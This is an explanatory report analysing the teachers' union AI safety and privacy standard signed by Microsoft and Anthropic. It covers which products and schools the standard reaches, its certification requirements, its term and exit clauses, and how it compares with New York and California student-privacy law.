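The two ISO certificates cover how a company manages security and privacy. ISO (2025), which publishes the standards, describes ISO 27701 as a framework for running and continually improving a system that protects personal information. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a system, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular child's essay is safe. Both of Microsoft's certificates expire more than a year before the AFT standard's two-year term ends, so the company will have to renew them.

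### Microsoft's missing AI certificate

ISO 42001 is the only certificate on the list designed for AI, and Microsoft does not hold it for its educational products. An ISO 42001 auditor examines areas such as governance, risk assessment, data management, human oversight and suppliers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026).

Microsoft already has the certificate for other products. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for workplace software, and Copilot Chat. Help Net Security reported that Microsoft first obtained the certificate in March 2025, and that the auditor found no failures to meet the requirements when recertifying the products in 2026. But the AFT standard excludes general-purpose workplace assistants, so an audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot does not replace an audit of the educational products.

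Principle 5 permits the delay because Microsoft disclosed a target date. That date is almost 16 months after the signing and leaves about eight months of the two-year term. The text requires a provider without a certificate only to be "actively pursuing" it and to state a target, so the date is not a firm deadline. If Microsoft missed it but was still working on the certificate, the Academy might struggle to show a breach of contract.

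### The federal authorization and other assurances

The missing federal authorization matters less for most schools. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews cloud services for use by federal agencies, and ordinary school districts are not federal agencies. The gap could matter for schools that the federal government runs, such as those for military families.

According to FedRAMP, certification shows that a provider has completed a standard assessment and shared enough information for an agency to make its own decision, but it "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is".

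The standard's FedRAMP wording was out of date when the parties signed it. On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP changed "authorization" to "certification" and replaced its impact levels, such as "Moderate", with classes A to D. A district that requires this certification should name the class it wants.

Addendum B also lists several items that Principle 5 does not require, including an entry in a cloud security registry and items on laws about children's privacy, student records, special education and accessibility. The notes on these laws are mostly statements by Microsoft and links to its own documents. For the federal special education law, for example, the company describes Microsoft 365's accessibility tools, which are useful but do not show that a school is giving a student the services the law requires.

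### The case for an "iron-clad" agreement

Weingarten called the standard an "iron-clad privacy agreement with real teeth" and said anything less than legally enforceable provisions would be a wish list. Sparks reported that Smith also said the agreement had to "have teeth", including provisions for audits and legal enforcement.

There is a good case that the standard improves on what schools had before. No company signed the union's 2024 guidelines, and parents cannot sue under FERPA. A small district would struggle to get Microsoft to rewrite its terms, but the standard gives it protections that Microsoft has already accepted. If Microsoft starts training a model on students' essays, the district can go straight to court.

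Gioino reported that Smith also relied on publicity, which he called "sunshine transparency". The standard does require a provider to list its known security incidents on its trust page and, if the union expels it, to publish the union's statements on its own site. This publicity could hurt a company that sells to schools, especially if districts come to expect the seal.

Mulgrew's argument was about what teachers can tell families. He described a parent who sees a teacher using AI and asks what is happening with the child's data. If the district has the terms, the teacher can say that the company may not train on the data, apart from the safety exception, and that the district can take action if the company breaks that rule, though only once someone discovers the violation.

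### Evidence of a violation

Providers have to give the Academy much of the evidence of their compliance only if it asks. Principle 5 requires them to hand over audit reports "upon request", and the same phrase applies to full penetration test results, the incident response plan and the yearly statement that the provider has not trained on Covered Data outside the safety exception.

Addendum B is better in two places, where the provider's duties do not depend on a request. The provider must document its certificates at signing and every year afterwards, and must send the Academy a summary of each penetration test within 30 days. These duties are consistent with the main text if the Academy receives the summaries automatically but has to ask for the full reports. Principle 6 also requires the provider to share an assessment of its security and its plans for improvement, or equivalent evidence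 from an independent source if sharing the plans would create a risk.

All of this goes to the Academy, often under confidentiality terms, so districts and parents may never see it. It is also better evidence of security than of how data is used in training. A penetration test can show whether an outsider could steal the student's essay, but not whether the company's own engineers used it to train a model. ISO 42001 is the audit most likely to examine how a company manages data for AI, and Microsoft's educational products lack it. The main evidence on training is therefore the senior officer's yearly statement and the provider's records of its safety processing. An employee might report a violation, but the standard does not mention whistleblowers.

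Part II of the agreement requires notices, including formal complaints, to go to the contact persons named in Addendum A. The published copy leaves those names blank, including those of the Academy's privacy officer and both sides' contacts for data breaches. The Academy and Microsoft had until 6 December 2026 to complete the addendum.

### A checklist that does not match the contract

Addendum D gives the Academy's privacy officer 25 tasks to confirm before a product handles live data, and ten more to repeat every year. Most correspond to duties in the main text, but some do not:

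| Checklist item | What the main text contains |
|---|---|
| Review the provider's "data map" | No duty to produce one, though providers must give customers information on data categories, storage and access |
| Review and approve the "AI Use Statement" | No mention of this document, which the Academy probably writes itself |
| Confirm the process for "required 30-day notices" | No 30-day notice period for changes to a product |
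| Review the provider's bias tests and equity report every year | Regular fairness tests, with no express duty to hand over the results, and a single independent study |
| Give families "required notices and materials" before launch | A general guide for families, with no rule that they must receive it before launch |

Like the 30-day notices, some other items may be left over from earlier drafts. They are still useful to the Academy, because its privacy officer must confirm every item before using a product. A provider that refused to supply a data map could lose the Academy as a customer, but the Academy could not easily revoke the provider's participation for withholding a document the contract does not require. A district that wants a data map has to ask for one in its own agreement.

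### Two years, or 60 days

The most serious weakness is that, under Part I, the principles last only two years from signing, so Microsoft's commitment ends in September 2028 unless both sides renew it in writing. The Academy's agreement with Anthropic has the same two-year term. Part II of the Microsoft agreement instead lasts for the term in "the applicable service agreement", which could be shorter or longer.

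Part II also allows a provider to leave on 60 days' written notice, without giving a reason. The Academy can end a provider's participation only over a serious or repeated violation that the provider has not resolved. If Microsoft gave notice on 5 January 2027, it could leave on 6 March, before its deadline to fund the independent study and almost ten months before its target date for ISO 42001.

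Districts that had already adopted the terms would keep them, because their contracts would still bind Microsoft. The bans on selling the data and training on it would continue after those contracts ended. But a district that had not asked for the protections could lose the chance to get them, and Microsoft could decline to include them when an existing contract came up for renewal.

"Iron-clad" is a reasonable description of the training ban once a district's contract includes it, provided someone can detect a violation. The term does not fit the standard itself, which its only signatory in September could leave on two months' notice. Modan reported that by November, Weingarten hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". A law could bind companies whether or not they had signed the standard, and they could not opt out.

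## November 2026: which products and schools are covered under Microsoft and Anthropic

When a district adds the standard to its contract with a company, the protections apply only to that company's educational products. Schools use a lot of software that does not qualify. How a district comes under the standard differs between the two companies that have signed.

### What counts as an educational product

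In the agreement that the National Academy for AI Instruction signed with Microsoft, an educational product has to meet four conditions:

- It is a service or feature that uses generative AI to produce its outputs.
- The company designed and marketed it primarily for students, educators and administrators.
- People log in to use it.
- They use it under an agreement between the company and a school, district or other educational body.

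The definition excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance. The standard does not cover them even when a school licenses them, unless education is their primary purpose.

Suppose a ninth-grader drafts a history essay in Word and pastes two paragraphs into Microsoft's Study and Learn agent, which asks her questions about her argument. The agent is almost certainly an educational product, so the pasted paragraphs are Covered Data. The full essay in Word is not, even though she used the same laptop and school login for both. The district's ordinary data agreement with Microsoft still protects the Word file, but the standard adds no further protection.

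The agreement contains no list of Microsoft's educational products. Applying the definition to some well-known ones gives these results:

| Microsoft product | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Study and Learn agent | Almost certainly | Microsoft built it for students' schoolwork |
| Learning Zone | Almost certainly, with a school login | It helps teachers create interactive lessons with AI |
| Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress | Yes | The agreement exempts them from one set of rules, which would be pointless if they were outside it |
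| Copilot Chat on a school account | Probably not | It is a general-purpose assistant with some special settings for schools |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, licensed by a school | Almost certainly not | It is a workplace assistant |
| Word, Outlook and Teams | No | They are general productivity and communication tools |
| Bing | No | It is a general search engine |

Speaker Coach shows that an educational feature can be covered even if the program containing it is not, since Microsoft offers it inside PowerPoint, a general-purpose program. A general-purpose feature, such as a button in Word that rewrites a paragraph, does not seem to become educational just because a student uses it.

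An education licence does not settle whether a product is covered either. Microsoft's terms for its education licensing programme list ten-year retention of audit logs and a tool for legal searches, neither of which is primarily educational. Career Coach, on the same list, is a better candidate because it has a student version, but it would qualify only if it uses generative AI.

### The uncertain status of Copilot Chat

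Copilot Chat is the most important case where coverage is unclear, because it is the Microsoft product most like the chatbots students already use at home. A district could argue that the school version is educational. Microsoft leaves it off by default for K-12 students and promotes its controls to schools.

The better argument is that Copilot Chat remains a general-purpose assistant. Microsoft's own statements also support this reading. In an addendum to the standard, Microsoft said it lacked the ISO 42001 certificate for its educational products, but it already holds one for Copilot Chat. If Microsoft counted Copilot Chat as an educational product, that statement would be at least partly wrong.

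If Copilot Chat is outside the standard, students lose more than its data protections, because the standard also does not govern their conversations there and its ban on companion-style features does not apply. An administrator who restricts students to Study and Learn keeps them within the standard, but one who allows Copilot Chat probably does not, and students are unlikely to notice the difference.

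A district can avoid the argument by listing the products it wants covered, including Copilot Chat, in its own agreement. Microsoft does not have to extend the protections to a general-purpose product, but a large district may have enough bargaining power to persuade it.

### Which schools can ask

The standard defines an education customer as an "educational entity located in the United States" that licenses an educational product. This includes private and charter schools as well as public districts, but not American schools in other countries.

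Read literally, the definition also includes universities. The AFT represents university faculty, and Anthropic sells universities a version of Claude that students can use. But the title refers to "schools", the preamble refers to school districts, and both announcements were about K-12 education. A university could make a reasonable case for the terms under the definition, but the company might not agree.

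### Microsoft's terms are opt-in

Under the signed text, a provider must follow the ten principles in the educational products it supplies to an education customer "who has opted in". Under the general terms, customers "may opt to include" the principles in their agreements. When Microsoft announced the deal in September, Gioino reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, "whether or not a district takes any action to adopt them", which the signed text does not support.

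Microsoft's fact sheet is consistent with the text. Under it, the company would make the protections "available" from 1 November, and districts "can add them" to new or existing agreements. Gioino also wrote that the standard would be enforceable "once written into" a district's agreement, which is hard to reconcile with automatic protection.

Smith may have meant that the offer would be open to everyone on that date. He may also have meant that Microsoft would follow the standard in its educational products for all schools, which would be simpler than keeping two versions. Students would benefit from that, but a district that had added nothing to its contract would have no right under the standard to complain if Microsoft stopped following it.

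Microsoft could still make the protections automatic by adding them to the Product Terms, the standing conditions that apply to its customers. The privacy and security entry dated 1 November 2026 in Microsoft's change log for those terms concerns Agent 365, a tool for managing AI agents, not the standard. This is only weak evidence that the protections aren't automatic, since Microsoft could use a separate addendum. It is safer for a district to treat the standard as opt-in unless Microsoft confirms otherwise in writing.

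The text gave Microsoft 90 days from signing, until 6 December 2026, to make the protections available on request. The company's own date of 1 November was five weeks before that deadline. The deadline applies to Microsoft, not to schools, and a district "can make the request at any time" while the standard lasts.

Once a district asks, Microsoft must "work diligently" to put the terms into its agreement, but there is no deadline, so this could take a week or several months. Microsoft must also make the request process easy to find and use, encourage districts to adopt the standard, and help them do so. This helps a small district without a privacy lawyer, as long as someone there knows the offer exists.

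Opting in applies all ten principles to every educational product the district gets from the company. Microsoft may not, for example, apply the training ban to Study and Learn but leave out Learning Zone. A district may already have a licence, a data agreement and an addendum required by its state, so its agreement should specify which document prevails if they conflict. The standard may not weaken any stronger protection in those documents.

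### Anthropic's agreement

The AFT was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced the Microsoft deal, according to Education Week (2026). Weingarten said at the time, "We want it to be an industry standard." The union announced Anthropic's agreement on 10 November, and Modan reported that it took effect the same day.

The AFT described the agreement as three enforceable principles, as summarised in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026):

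- Anthropic may use student data only for authorised educational purposes. It may never sell the data or use it for targeted advertising, and schools control how long it is kept.
- Products must have safeguards designed for schools, and educators remain responsible for teaching and other important decisions about students.
- Schools, educators and families must get plain-language information about how the products work, what data they collect and where they fall short.

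Anthropic did not sign a lighter version, although the list leaves out the ban on training. Its agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction has ten principles, and the first is the same training ban, with an exception for safety and security. The definitions of Student Data, Covered Data, Telemetry Data and educational products also match Microsoft's.

Microsoft's exemption for Speaker Coach and its target date for ISO 42001 do not extend to Anthropic, because both appear under Microsoft's name in an addendum of notes on individual companies.

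Microsoft's contract with the Academy has blank spaces for seven more companies, but Anthropic signed a separate contract. This makes it easier for the Academy to change the terms with one company without the other's signature. Over time, the standard could come to differ slightly between the two companies, and a district that buys from both would have to check each version.

Both agreements start on the date of signature. If Anthropic signed on 10 November, its 90 days to make the protections available end on 8 February 2027. Microsoft signed two days before its announcement, and if Anthropic also signed early, its deadline is earlier.

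### "Automatically" covered

The two deals appear to differ most in coverage. The AFT said the standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, its free product for educators. Modan also reported that the terms would apply to existing agreements, so a district that already had Claude for Teachers on 10 November would not need to request them.

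This would be an improvement on Microsoft's arrangement, because many districts will never opt in. But it is unclear how it works legally. Anthropic's agreement with the Academy uses the same language on this point as Microsoft's, requiring the company to make the protections available "upon request" and to follow the principles for customers who have "opted in". *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) reported that the company "will allow districts more contract protections", which also sounds more like an option.

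In late November, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which form its contract with districts, did not mention the standard. They included a common type of clause that makes the terms and the documents they incorporate the parties' "entire understanding" about the service. A district that sued over a breach of the standard might therefore have to explain why a promise to the Academy was part of its own contract.

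Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in a public school's or district's rights during a current order. The clause is meant to stop Anthropic from making the terms worse. Read literally, it also prevents Anthropic from adding the standard's rights to an existing order without the district's agreement, though a district would be very unlikely to refuse better terms.

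Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the company would honour the agreements, NJTODAY.NEWS reported. Anthropic would also find it embarrassing to tell a school that the union's announcement was wrong. But a district that wants to rely on the standard in court should get a short written amendment from Anthropic. A district that signs up after 10 November has even more reason to do so, since the AFT's statement was about existing agreements.

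### Teachers who signed up on their own

Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers* describes two forms of the product. A teacher can verify her employment and accept the K-12 terms herself, or a district can set up an organisation and accept the terms once for everyone. Both are free until 30 July 2028.

The standard probably covers only the second form. A product counts as educational only if it is used under an agreement between the company and an "educational entity", and an individual teacher is not one. The AFT's announcement also referred only to agreements with districts. Teachers who signed up on their own, which was the only way to get the product in July, still have Anthropic's promise not to train on their conversations, but the standard's protections do not appear to apply to them.

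When a district sets up an organisation, teachers who verified with an email address on its domain automatically move into the district's centrally managed account, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*.

The move has a drawback for teachers, because the district's main administrator can turn on a tool to read or delete any member's chats, files and projects. A teacher who asks Claude how to respond to a poor evaluation, or what her contract says about overtime, might not want her employer to see the conversation. The standard does not prevent this, because it binds only companies. This is a notable gap in an agreement that a union negotiated, and local unions would have to close it in their labour contracts.

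### How Anthropic's own terms compare

A district using Claude for Teachers already had a data agreement with Anthropic before the union's deal. Some of its terms are stronger than the standard and some are weaker:

| | Anthropic's K-12 terms | The standard, as Microsoft signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None on inputs or outputs | None on any Covered Data, including metadata and de-identified copies, apart from the safety exception |
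| Notice of a data breach | Within 48 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 72 hours of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 180 days from active systems once the district starts deletion, with exceptions |
| Re-identifying people in de-identified data | Anthropic promises not to try | No express promise |
| Audits by the district | Once a year, usually at the district's expense | No express right |
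| Time to fix a serious breach of contract | 30 days before the district can end the agreement | Left to the district's agreement |

Anthropic's 48-hour deadline is shorter than the standard's, but it may start later. It starts when Anthropic becomes aware of a breach, whereas the standard's starts at a reasonable suspicion. If a company suspected a leak on Monday and confirmed it on Friday, the standard would require notice sooner. Ideally, a district would have both rules.

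The standard mainly adds a wider training ban here. Anthropic's terms protect what a teacher types and what Claude writes back. They do not expressly stop the company from training on records of when and for how long she used Claude, although the data agreement limits what Anthropic may do with personal information in general. The standard treats those records as Covered Data if they can reasonably be linked to her.

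Anthropic's terms are weakest on compensation. They limit damages to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Claude for Teachers is free, so the limit for most districts is $100, unless state law overrides it. Notifying several thousand families about a leak would cost far more than that in postage alone. The standard does not clearly raise the limit.

Lawsuits by outsiders are also a risk for the district. Anthropic agrees to defend customers only against intellectual property claims over "paid use", so a district on the free plan gets no protection. The district must defend Anthropic against outside claims related to the data it submits, except where state law forbids this or to the extent that the claim results from Anthropic's own violation of the law or the contract. If a teacher uploads records without permission and a family sues Anthropic, the district could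 have to pay.

Disputes normally go to arbitration in San Francisco. The addendum removes this requirement for public districts whose state law prohibits it, and it applies every public district's own state law instead of California's. Private schools get neither change. Any customer can still ask a court to stop a violation, which may be the most useful remedy when damages are limited to $100.

### A product for adults that holds children's data

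Anthropic does not offer student accounts in Claude for Teachers, so several of the standard's best-known protections barely apply to it. These include the protections against companion chatbots that befriend students, stricter settings for children under 13, and safeguards against AI agents submitting homework from student accounts.

The restriction also makes the product easier to fit into districts that have limited students' use of AI, such as New York City.

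Children's data can still enter the product even though students don't use it. Anthropic's data agreement covers students' names, grades, test results, discipline records and special education data that districts may submit. A teacher who asks Claude to adapt a lesson for a boy with dyslexia may enter more sensitive information about him than he would type himself. He probably won't know, since he never sees the product. For him, the rules on training, storage and deletion matter much more than those on chatbot behaviour.

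Anthropic does not collect data directly from students through Claude for Teachers, which probably keeps most use of the product outside COPPA. FERPA still applies to the school, and Anthropic's terms require the customer to guarantee that it has the legal authority to share student records.

Like Copilot Chat, Claude for Teachers is hard to classify because it is largely a general-purpose assistant with additions for teachers. It also includes Claude Code and Cowork. The standard excludes software development and workplace-assistance products, so it may not cover a teacher who uses Cowork to reorganise a folder of student work. The better reading is that it does, because Anthropic packages and markets the whole product for educators.

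A district could make the same argument to Microsoft. If a general assistant becomes an educational product once a company gives it a school edition and school terms, the school version of Copilot Chat has a stronger claim to coverage than it first appears. Microsoft could reply that Claude for Teachers is a separate product with its own name and sign-up process, while Copilot Chat is the same assistant that offices use. The Academy and Microsoft have little reason to leave the question open, and they could settle it by adding one sentence in an amendment.

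Other companies' tools are more clearly outside what Microsoft and Anthropic signed. Claude for Teachers connects to services from MagicSchool, TeachFX and Canva, but Anthropic's K-12 terms say it is not responsible for features that third parties supply. A teacher who sends a class list through one of these connections must rely on the other company's terms. The same is true of a classroom app that a start-up builds on Claude or a Microsoft model, because the start-up is a customer of the company that signed and is not bound by the signature.

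### Who has signed by December 2026

By early December, the AFT had announced agreements with two companies:

| Company | Status | How districts are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed on 7 September 2026 | On request, from 1 November |
| Anthropic | Announced on 10 November 2026 | Automatically for existing Claude for Teachers agreements, according to the AFT |
| OpenAI | In talks in September, with no agreement announced | Not covered |
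| Google | Has not signed | Not covered |

OpenAI is the most conspicuous company that has not signed an agreement. It is the Academy's second-largest funder and has its own free product for teachers. In September, Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" to make this kind of agreement and that she hoped they would sign soon, Gioino reported. OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's request for comment at the time.

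A note in Principle 3 of the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft uses an OpenAI service as its example of a product that stores no prompts or replies, so the drafters evidently had OpenAI in mind. Under the preamble, vendors who "cannot meet these requirements" are not eligible to serve the Academy. OpenAI could meet the requirements without having signed, so its role at the Academy does not necessarily break this rule. But the longer OpenAI, a founding partner, goes without signing, the harder it becomes for the Academy to present the standard as a condition of working with the Academy.

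Google's absence affects more classrooms because Google is the leading supplier of education technology in US schools. It does not fund the Academy, and the union has less influence over it. K-12 Dive reported in September that Weingarten hoped companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would sign. A district that relies on Google's software can ask for equivalent terms, but Google has not committed to offering them.

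### How many schools are covered

AFT (2026) announced that the Anthropic agreement makes the standards enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools", which is the closest thing to an adoption figure. This could be a small percentage of the roughly 100,000 public schools in the United States. A few large districts could account for many of the schools covered, since New York City alone has about 1,600.

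The figure also depends on coverage being automatic, so it presumably includes schools in districts that already had Claude for Teachers, whether or not anyone there had read the standard. That makes it a poor measure of demand for the protections. If districts turn out to need a written amendment, the standard could be enforceable in far fewer schools.

Microsoft offered the protections to every US district, but neither the company nor the union has said how many have opted in. The number of amended contracts would be the best measure of whether the opt-in works, and Microsoft should be able to count them easily, since it has to process each request.

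## How the standard compares with existing rules, and what critics say

Some of the standard's main promises were already law in New York and California when Weingarten and Smith signed it. New York's Education Law 2-d restricts what companies may do with student data they receive from schools. California passed its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) in 2014. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a major update, Assembly Bill 1159, on 10 September 2026, the day after the AFT and Microsoft announced their deal. It bans companies from training AI on student data and takes effect for schools in 2027 (Echelman, *Tech companies are selling kids' data*, 2026).

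| | The standard | New York | California until 2027 | California from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Banned, even with de-identified data, apart from the safety exception | No rule that names AI, but a ban on using student data to develop or improve products | No rule that names AI, and companies may use data to improve their services | Banned with identifiable student data, though companies may still improve their services |
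| Sale and advertising | No sale and no advertising use | No sale and no advertising use | No sale, except in a company takeover, and no targeted advertising | Same, with new exceptions for some testing and enrolment services |
| Deletion | Within 180 days of a district's request, with exceptions and possibly longer for backups | As the contract specifies | When the school asks, with no fixed deadline | Also when the company no longer needs the data |
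| Notice of a breach to the school | 72 hours | Seven calendar days | No deadline in this law | No deadline in this law |
| Who can sue the company | Districts that adopt the terms, the Academy and the AFT | No express right for families, but the state can fine companies | Officials and private plaintiffs, through the state's unfair competition law | Also students who suffer damage, and their parents |

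### New York's ban on improving products with student data

New York's regulations forbid companies to use student data for any "commercial or marketing purpose". The state education department's *Personally Identifiable Information Part 121 Terms* (2019) defines this to include using the data to "develop, improve or market products or services to students", and the department's *Guidance for schools on Parents’ Bill of Rights Implementation* (2025) repeats the definition. A company that trains its school chatbot on students' essays is improving a product, so the ban probably covers AI training, though it doesn't mention it.

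The standard still adds protections in New York. The state law protects identifiable information from a school's student records, which may not cover an unfinished chat. It protects teachers' data only from their annual performance reviews, so it doesn't cover lesson plans. The standard covers both unfinished chats and lesson plans, and its ban on training AI with this data extends to de-identified copies.

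New York gives families more information, however. Unlike the standard, it requires districts to publish on their websites, for each contract that involves student data, what the company may use the data for, when the contract ends and what happens to the data then.

The state also has powers that the standard does not give the Academy or districts. According to the New York State Senate's *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information* (2024), the education department's chief privacy officer can inspect a company's premises and records. If a company knowingly or recklessly allows a leak, the officer can bar it from student data statewide for up to five years, which would hurt it far more than losing the union's seal.

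The fines are small by comparison. A company that fails to report a leak properly can owe $5,000 or up to $10 for each person affected, whichever is greater. If a leak affects 3,000 students, the fine is at most $30,000, which is very little for Microsoft. A company must also pay for the district's notices to families.

The two sets of rules work well together in the earlier example, in which an engineer notices a leak on Monday 1 March 2027. The standard requires the company to tell the district by Thursday 4 March, while the state regulations would allow it until 8 March. The standard has no deadline for telling parents, but New York gives the district 10 days to inform the state and 60 days to inform families, unless telling families would interfere with a police investigation or expose an unfixed security flaw. If the district hears on 4 March, it must normally tell parents by 3 May.

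### California's new ban on AI training

SOPIPA's limits on product development were weaker than New York's. The earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 22584*, banned sales and targeted advertising but let companies use student information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" their services. A company could reasonably have read that as permission to train AI. In its January 2026 analysis of the bill, *AB 1159 (Addis)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the state's privacy laws contained "gaps and loopholes".

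The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), bans companies from using identifiable student information to train generative AI or develop an AI system. But it also keeps the old exception for improving services, which applies to all the bans. A company could argue that training its AI tutor on students' answers improves the tutor. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave little of the ban, but the AFT standard avoids it.

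The law also lets companies improve educational products with de-identified student information, which probably includes training AI on it. The standard forbids that.

In other respects California's law is stricter than the standard:

- A company that uses de-identified data must publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, except to test its own methods. It must also let the school review those methods before it uses the data.
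- It may keep information only as long as the original purpose reasonably requires. It must have a written retention policy with a time frame, which parents, students and school staff can request.
- It may not knowingly collect or keep information about a student's immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity, or reproductive or sexual health.

The last rule will be hard to apply to chatbots, because a student can type anything. If a teacher asks for an essay about the student's life and a boy writes that he is gay, a chatbot company may have to decide what to do with the essay.

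The law also covers more products than the standard. From 2027 it applies to a service that a company knows schools use and that it designed or marketed for school purposes. The old version applied only if the company had both designed and marketed the service for school purposes and schools were its main users. Because Microsoft promotes the school version of Copilot Chat to schools, the new law could cover it, while the standard probably doesn't. The law also covers ordinary educational software, such as the learning platform Canvas, while the standard is limited to generative AI.

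### Can a student sue over AI training?

Private plaintiffs may have been able to sue under the old law through California's unfair competition law, according to the law firm Cooley. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the non-profit that sponsored AB 1159, counted only one public enforcement action in a decade (*Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law*, 2026).

AB 1159 lets a student who has suffered actual damages sue for those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. Parents can sue on a child's behalf, and students can join a class action. If 2,000 students proved that one violation had harmed them and each counted as a plaintiff, the company would owe at least $1 million. By contrast, Anthropic's K-12 terms let most districts with free Claude for Teachers accounts recover no more than $100.

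The student must first give the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the problem for her in that time, or agrees to do so within a reasonable period, her individual case cannot continue.

The requirement in California's law that families prove damage is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a company trained a model on the seventh-grader's essay about her parents' divorce, and nobody outside the company ever saw the essay. She would have a legitimate complaint but might be unable to show any loss. If her district had adopted the standard, it could ask a court to stop the training before anyone could prove harm, or it could end the contract if the company refused to stop.

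### Which promises were new

Most of the basic data promises restated duties that already existed somewhere in the country. The standard's additions are mainly its wider training ban and its rules on how AI behaves:

| Promise | How new it was in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sale or targeted advertising | Already law in New York and California |
| Parental consent for children under 13 | Already required by COPPA |
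| Deletion at the school's request | Already law in California, but without the 180-day limit |
| Notice of a breach | Already law in New York, but with a longer deadline |
| No AI training on identifiable student data | Probably already covered in New York, and signed into law in California three days after Microsoft signed the standard |
| No AI training on de-identified data or teachers' lesson plans | Stricter than New York's rules, and than California's on de-identified data |
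| No companion chatbots, and limits on AI that takes actions | Absent from both states' student privacy laws |
| An independent study of how well AI works for different students | Absent from both states' student privacy laws |

Microsoft had also accepted some of these limits in its own contracts, under which it acted as a processor, following its customers' instructions. In the agreement that the National Academy for AI Instruction published, Microsoft states that its existing data agreement acknowledges FERPA compliance. In its *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, the company says the commitments reflect principles it has "long championed".

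Microsoft may therefore have conceded less in the basic data promises than Weingarten's description of a "hard-fought" agreement suggests. But the standard is more precise than a general promise to follow instructions. For example, a district that has adopted it can cite a sentence that forbids Microsoft from benchmarking a model on de-identified essays, which a general promise leaves open to dispute.

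Offering the same terms to many districts was not new either. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network that helps schools manage privacy contracts, publishes a model agreement with an optional clause that lets a company offer one district's terms to others in the state. The AFT's version makes the offer national and lets a union object if the company breaks its commitments.

### Were there no "meaningful" rules?

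When the AFT made its announcement in New York, the state's regulations already barred companies from using student data to improve their products, and the state could fine violators. The union's claim that no meaningful rules existed was wrong about student data in that state.

The union has a better case on how AI behaves, because neither New York's student privacy law nor California's addresses whether a school chatbot may pretend to be a child's friend. Weingarten made a more careful version of the claim at the announcement, saying that federal and state laws were lacking when it came to enforcing guardrails, K-12 Dive reported. California has taken only one enforcement action in a decade, which supports her claim.

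Both houses of California's legislature had already passed AB 1159 when the AFT issued its release. The AFT's state affiliate supported the bill, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy for every student*. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes other new state laws that penalise technology companies for harm to children and let families opt out of school laptops. The standard does not give parents that choice.

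### "Keep AI out of public education"

Some teachers' unions want AI products kept out of schools rather than offered on better terms. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, wants schools to do without AI "until we fully understand its risks and dangers". It belongs to the National Education Association (NEA), the other big national teachers' union.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls for a moratorium on all generative AI products that students use, from preschool through high school. It supplies local unions with requests for information from employers, demands to bargain and resolutions for school committees (the state's school boards). It also includes a page by the Somerville union, which wants an immediate pause on all use of generative AI and AI agents, including by teachers,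 until the union and the district agree on contract language and student policies.

The association worries that students will think less independently, that AI will replace union jobs and that private companies will collect families' data. It calls lessons in AI literacy a "Trojan Horse". Some people outside unions also support a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a moratorium on AI in schools.

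The best reply is that a district can adopt the standard without letting students use AI. Teachers in a district with a moratorium may still enter students' names, grades and essays into an AI tool, and someone has to decide what the company may do with that information. According to Sparks, Mulgrew takes this position in New York and wants teachers who are trained in AI to examine the products before the city considers lifting its moratorium.

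The standard addresses the privacy objection but not the others. A contract on data and safety can't stop students from relying on AI to think for them, and it doesn't protect jobs. The union's seal might make it easier to sell AI to a hesitant school board. On the other hand, the association's condition could keep AI out indefinitely, because nobody *fully* understands the risks of any classroom technology. A moratorium would be easier to defend if it specified what evidence would end it.

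### Should a union write rules for the whole country?

Supporters of school choice, who want to help families use alternatives to their assigned public school, raise another objection. The Educational Freedom Institute says in *AFT and Microsoft Reach AI Privacy Agreement for Schools* that the deal could affect parental oversight. It adds in *Teachers Unions and Microsoft Announce AI Safety Agreement* that union-developed safety standards could become part of decisions about funding AI tools, and notes that the agreement does not address parents' rights over the curriculum.

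The AFT represents school employees, whose interests sometimes differ from those of parents. A state agency writing a regulation would normally publish a draft and invite comments, but the AFT and Microsoft had no duty to do either. The union can also expel a company from the standard and publicise its reasons, which could influence what schools buy.

However, no district has to adopt the standard, so the union is far from dictating rules to the nation's schools. School boards, which voters elect in most of the country, can ignore it or negotiate something else. Private and charter schools can request the same protections. If the union expels a company, any school can keep using its products.

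The complaint about parents is stronger, because under the standard they cannot refuse consent for a teenager, enforce the privacy terms or insist that a company explain what it did with their child's data. California will let parents sue on behalf of a child who is harmed, and New York requires districts to tell parents about data leaks. The AFT could have asked for similar rights in the standard.

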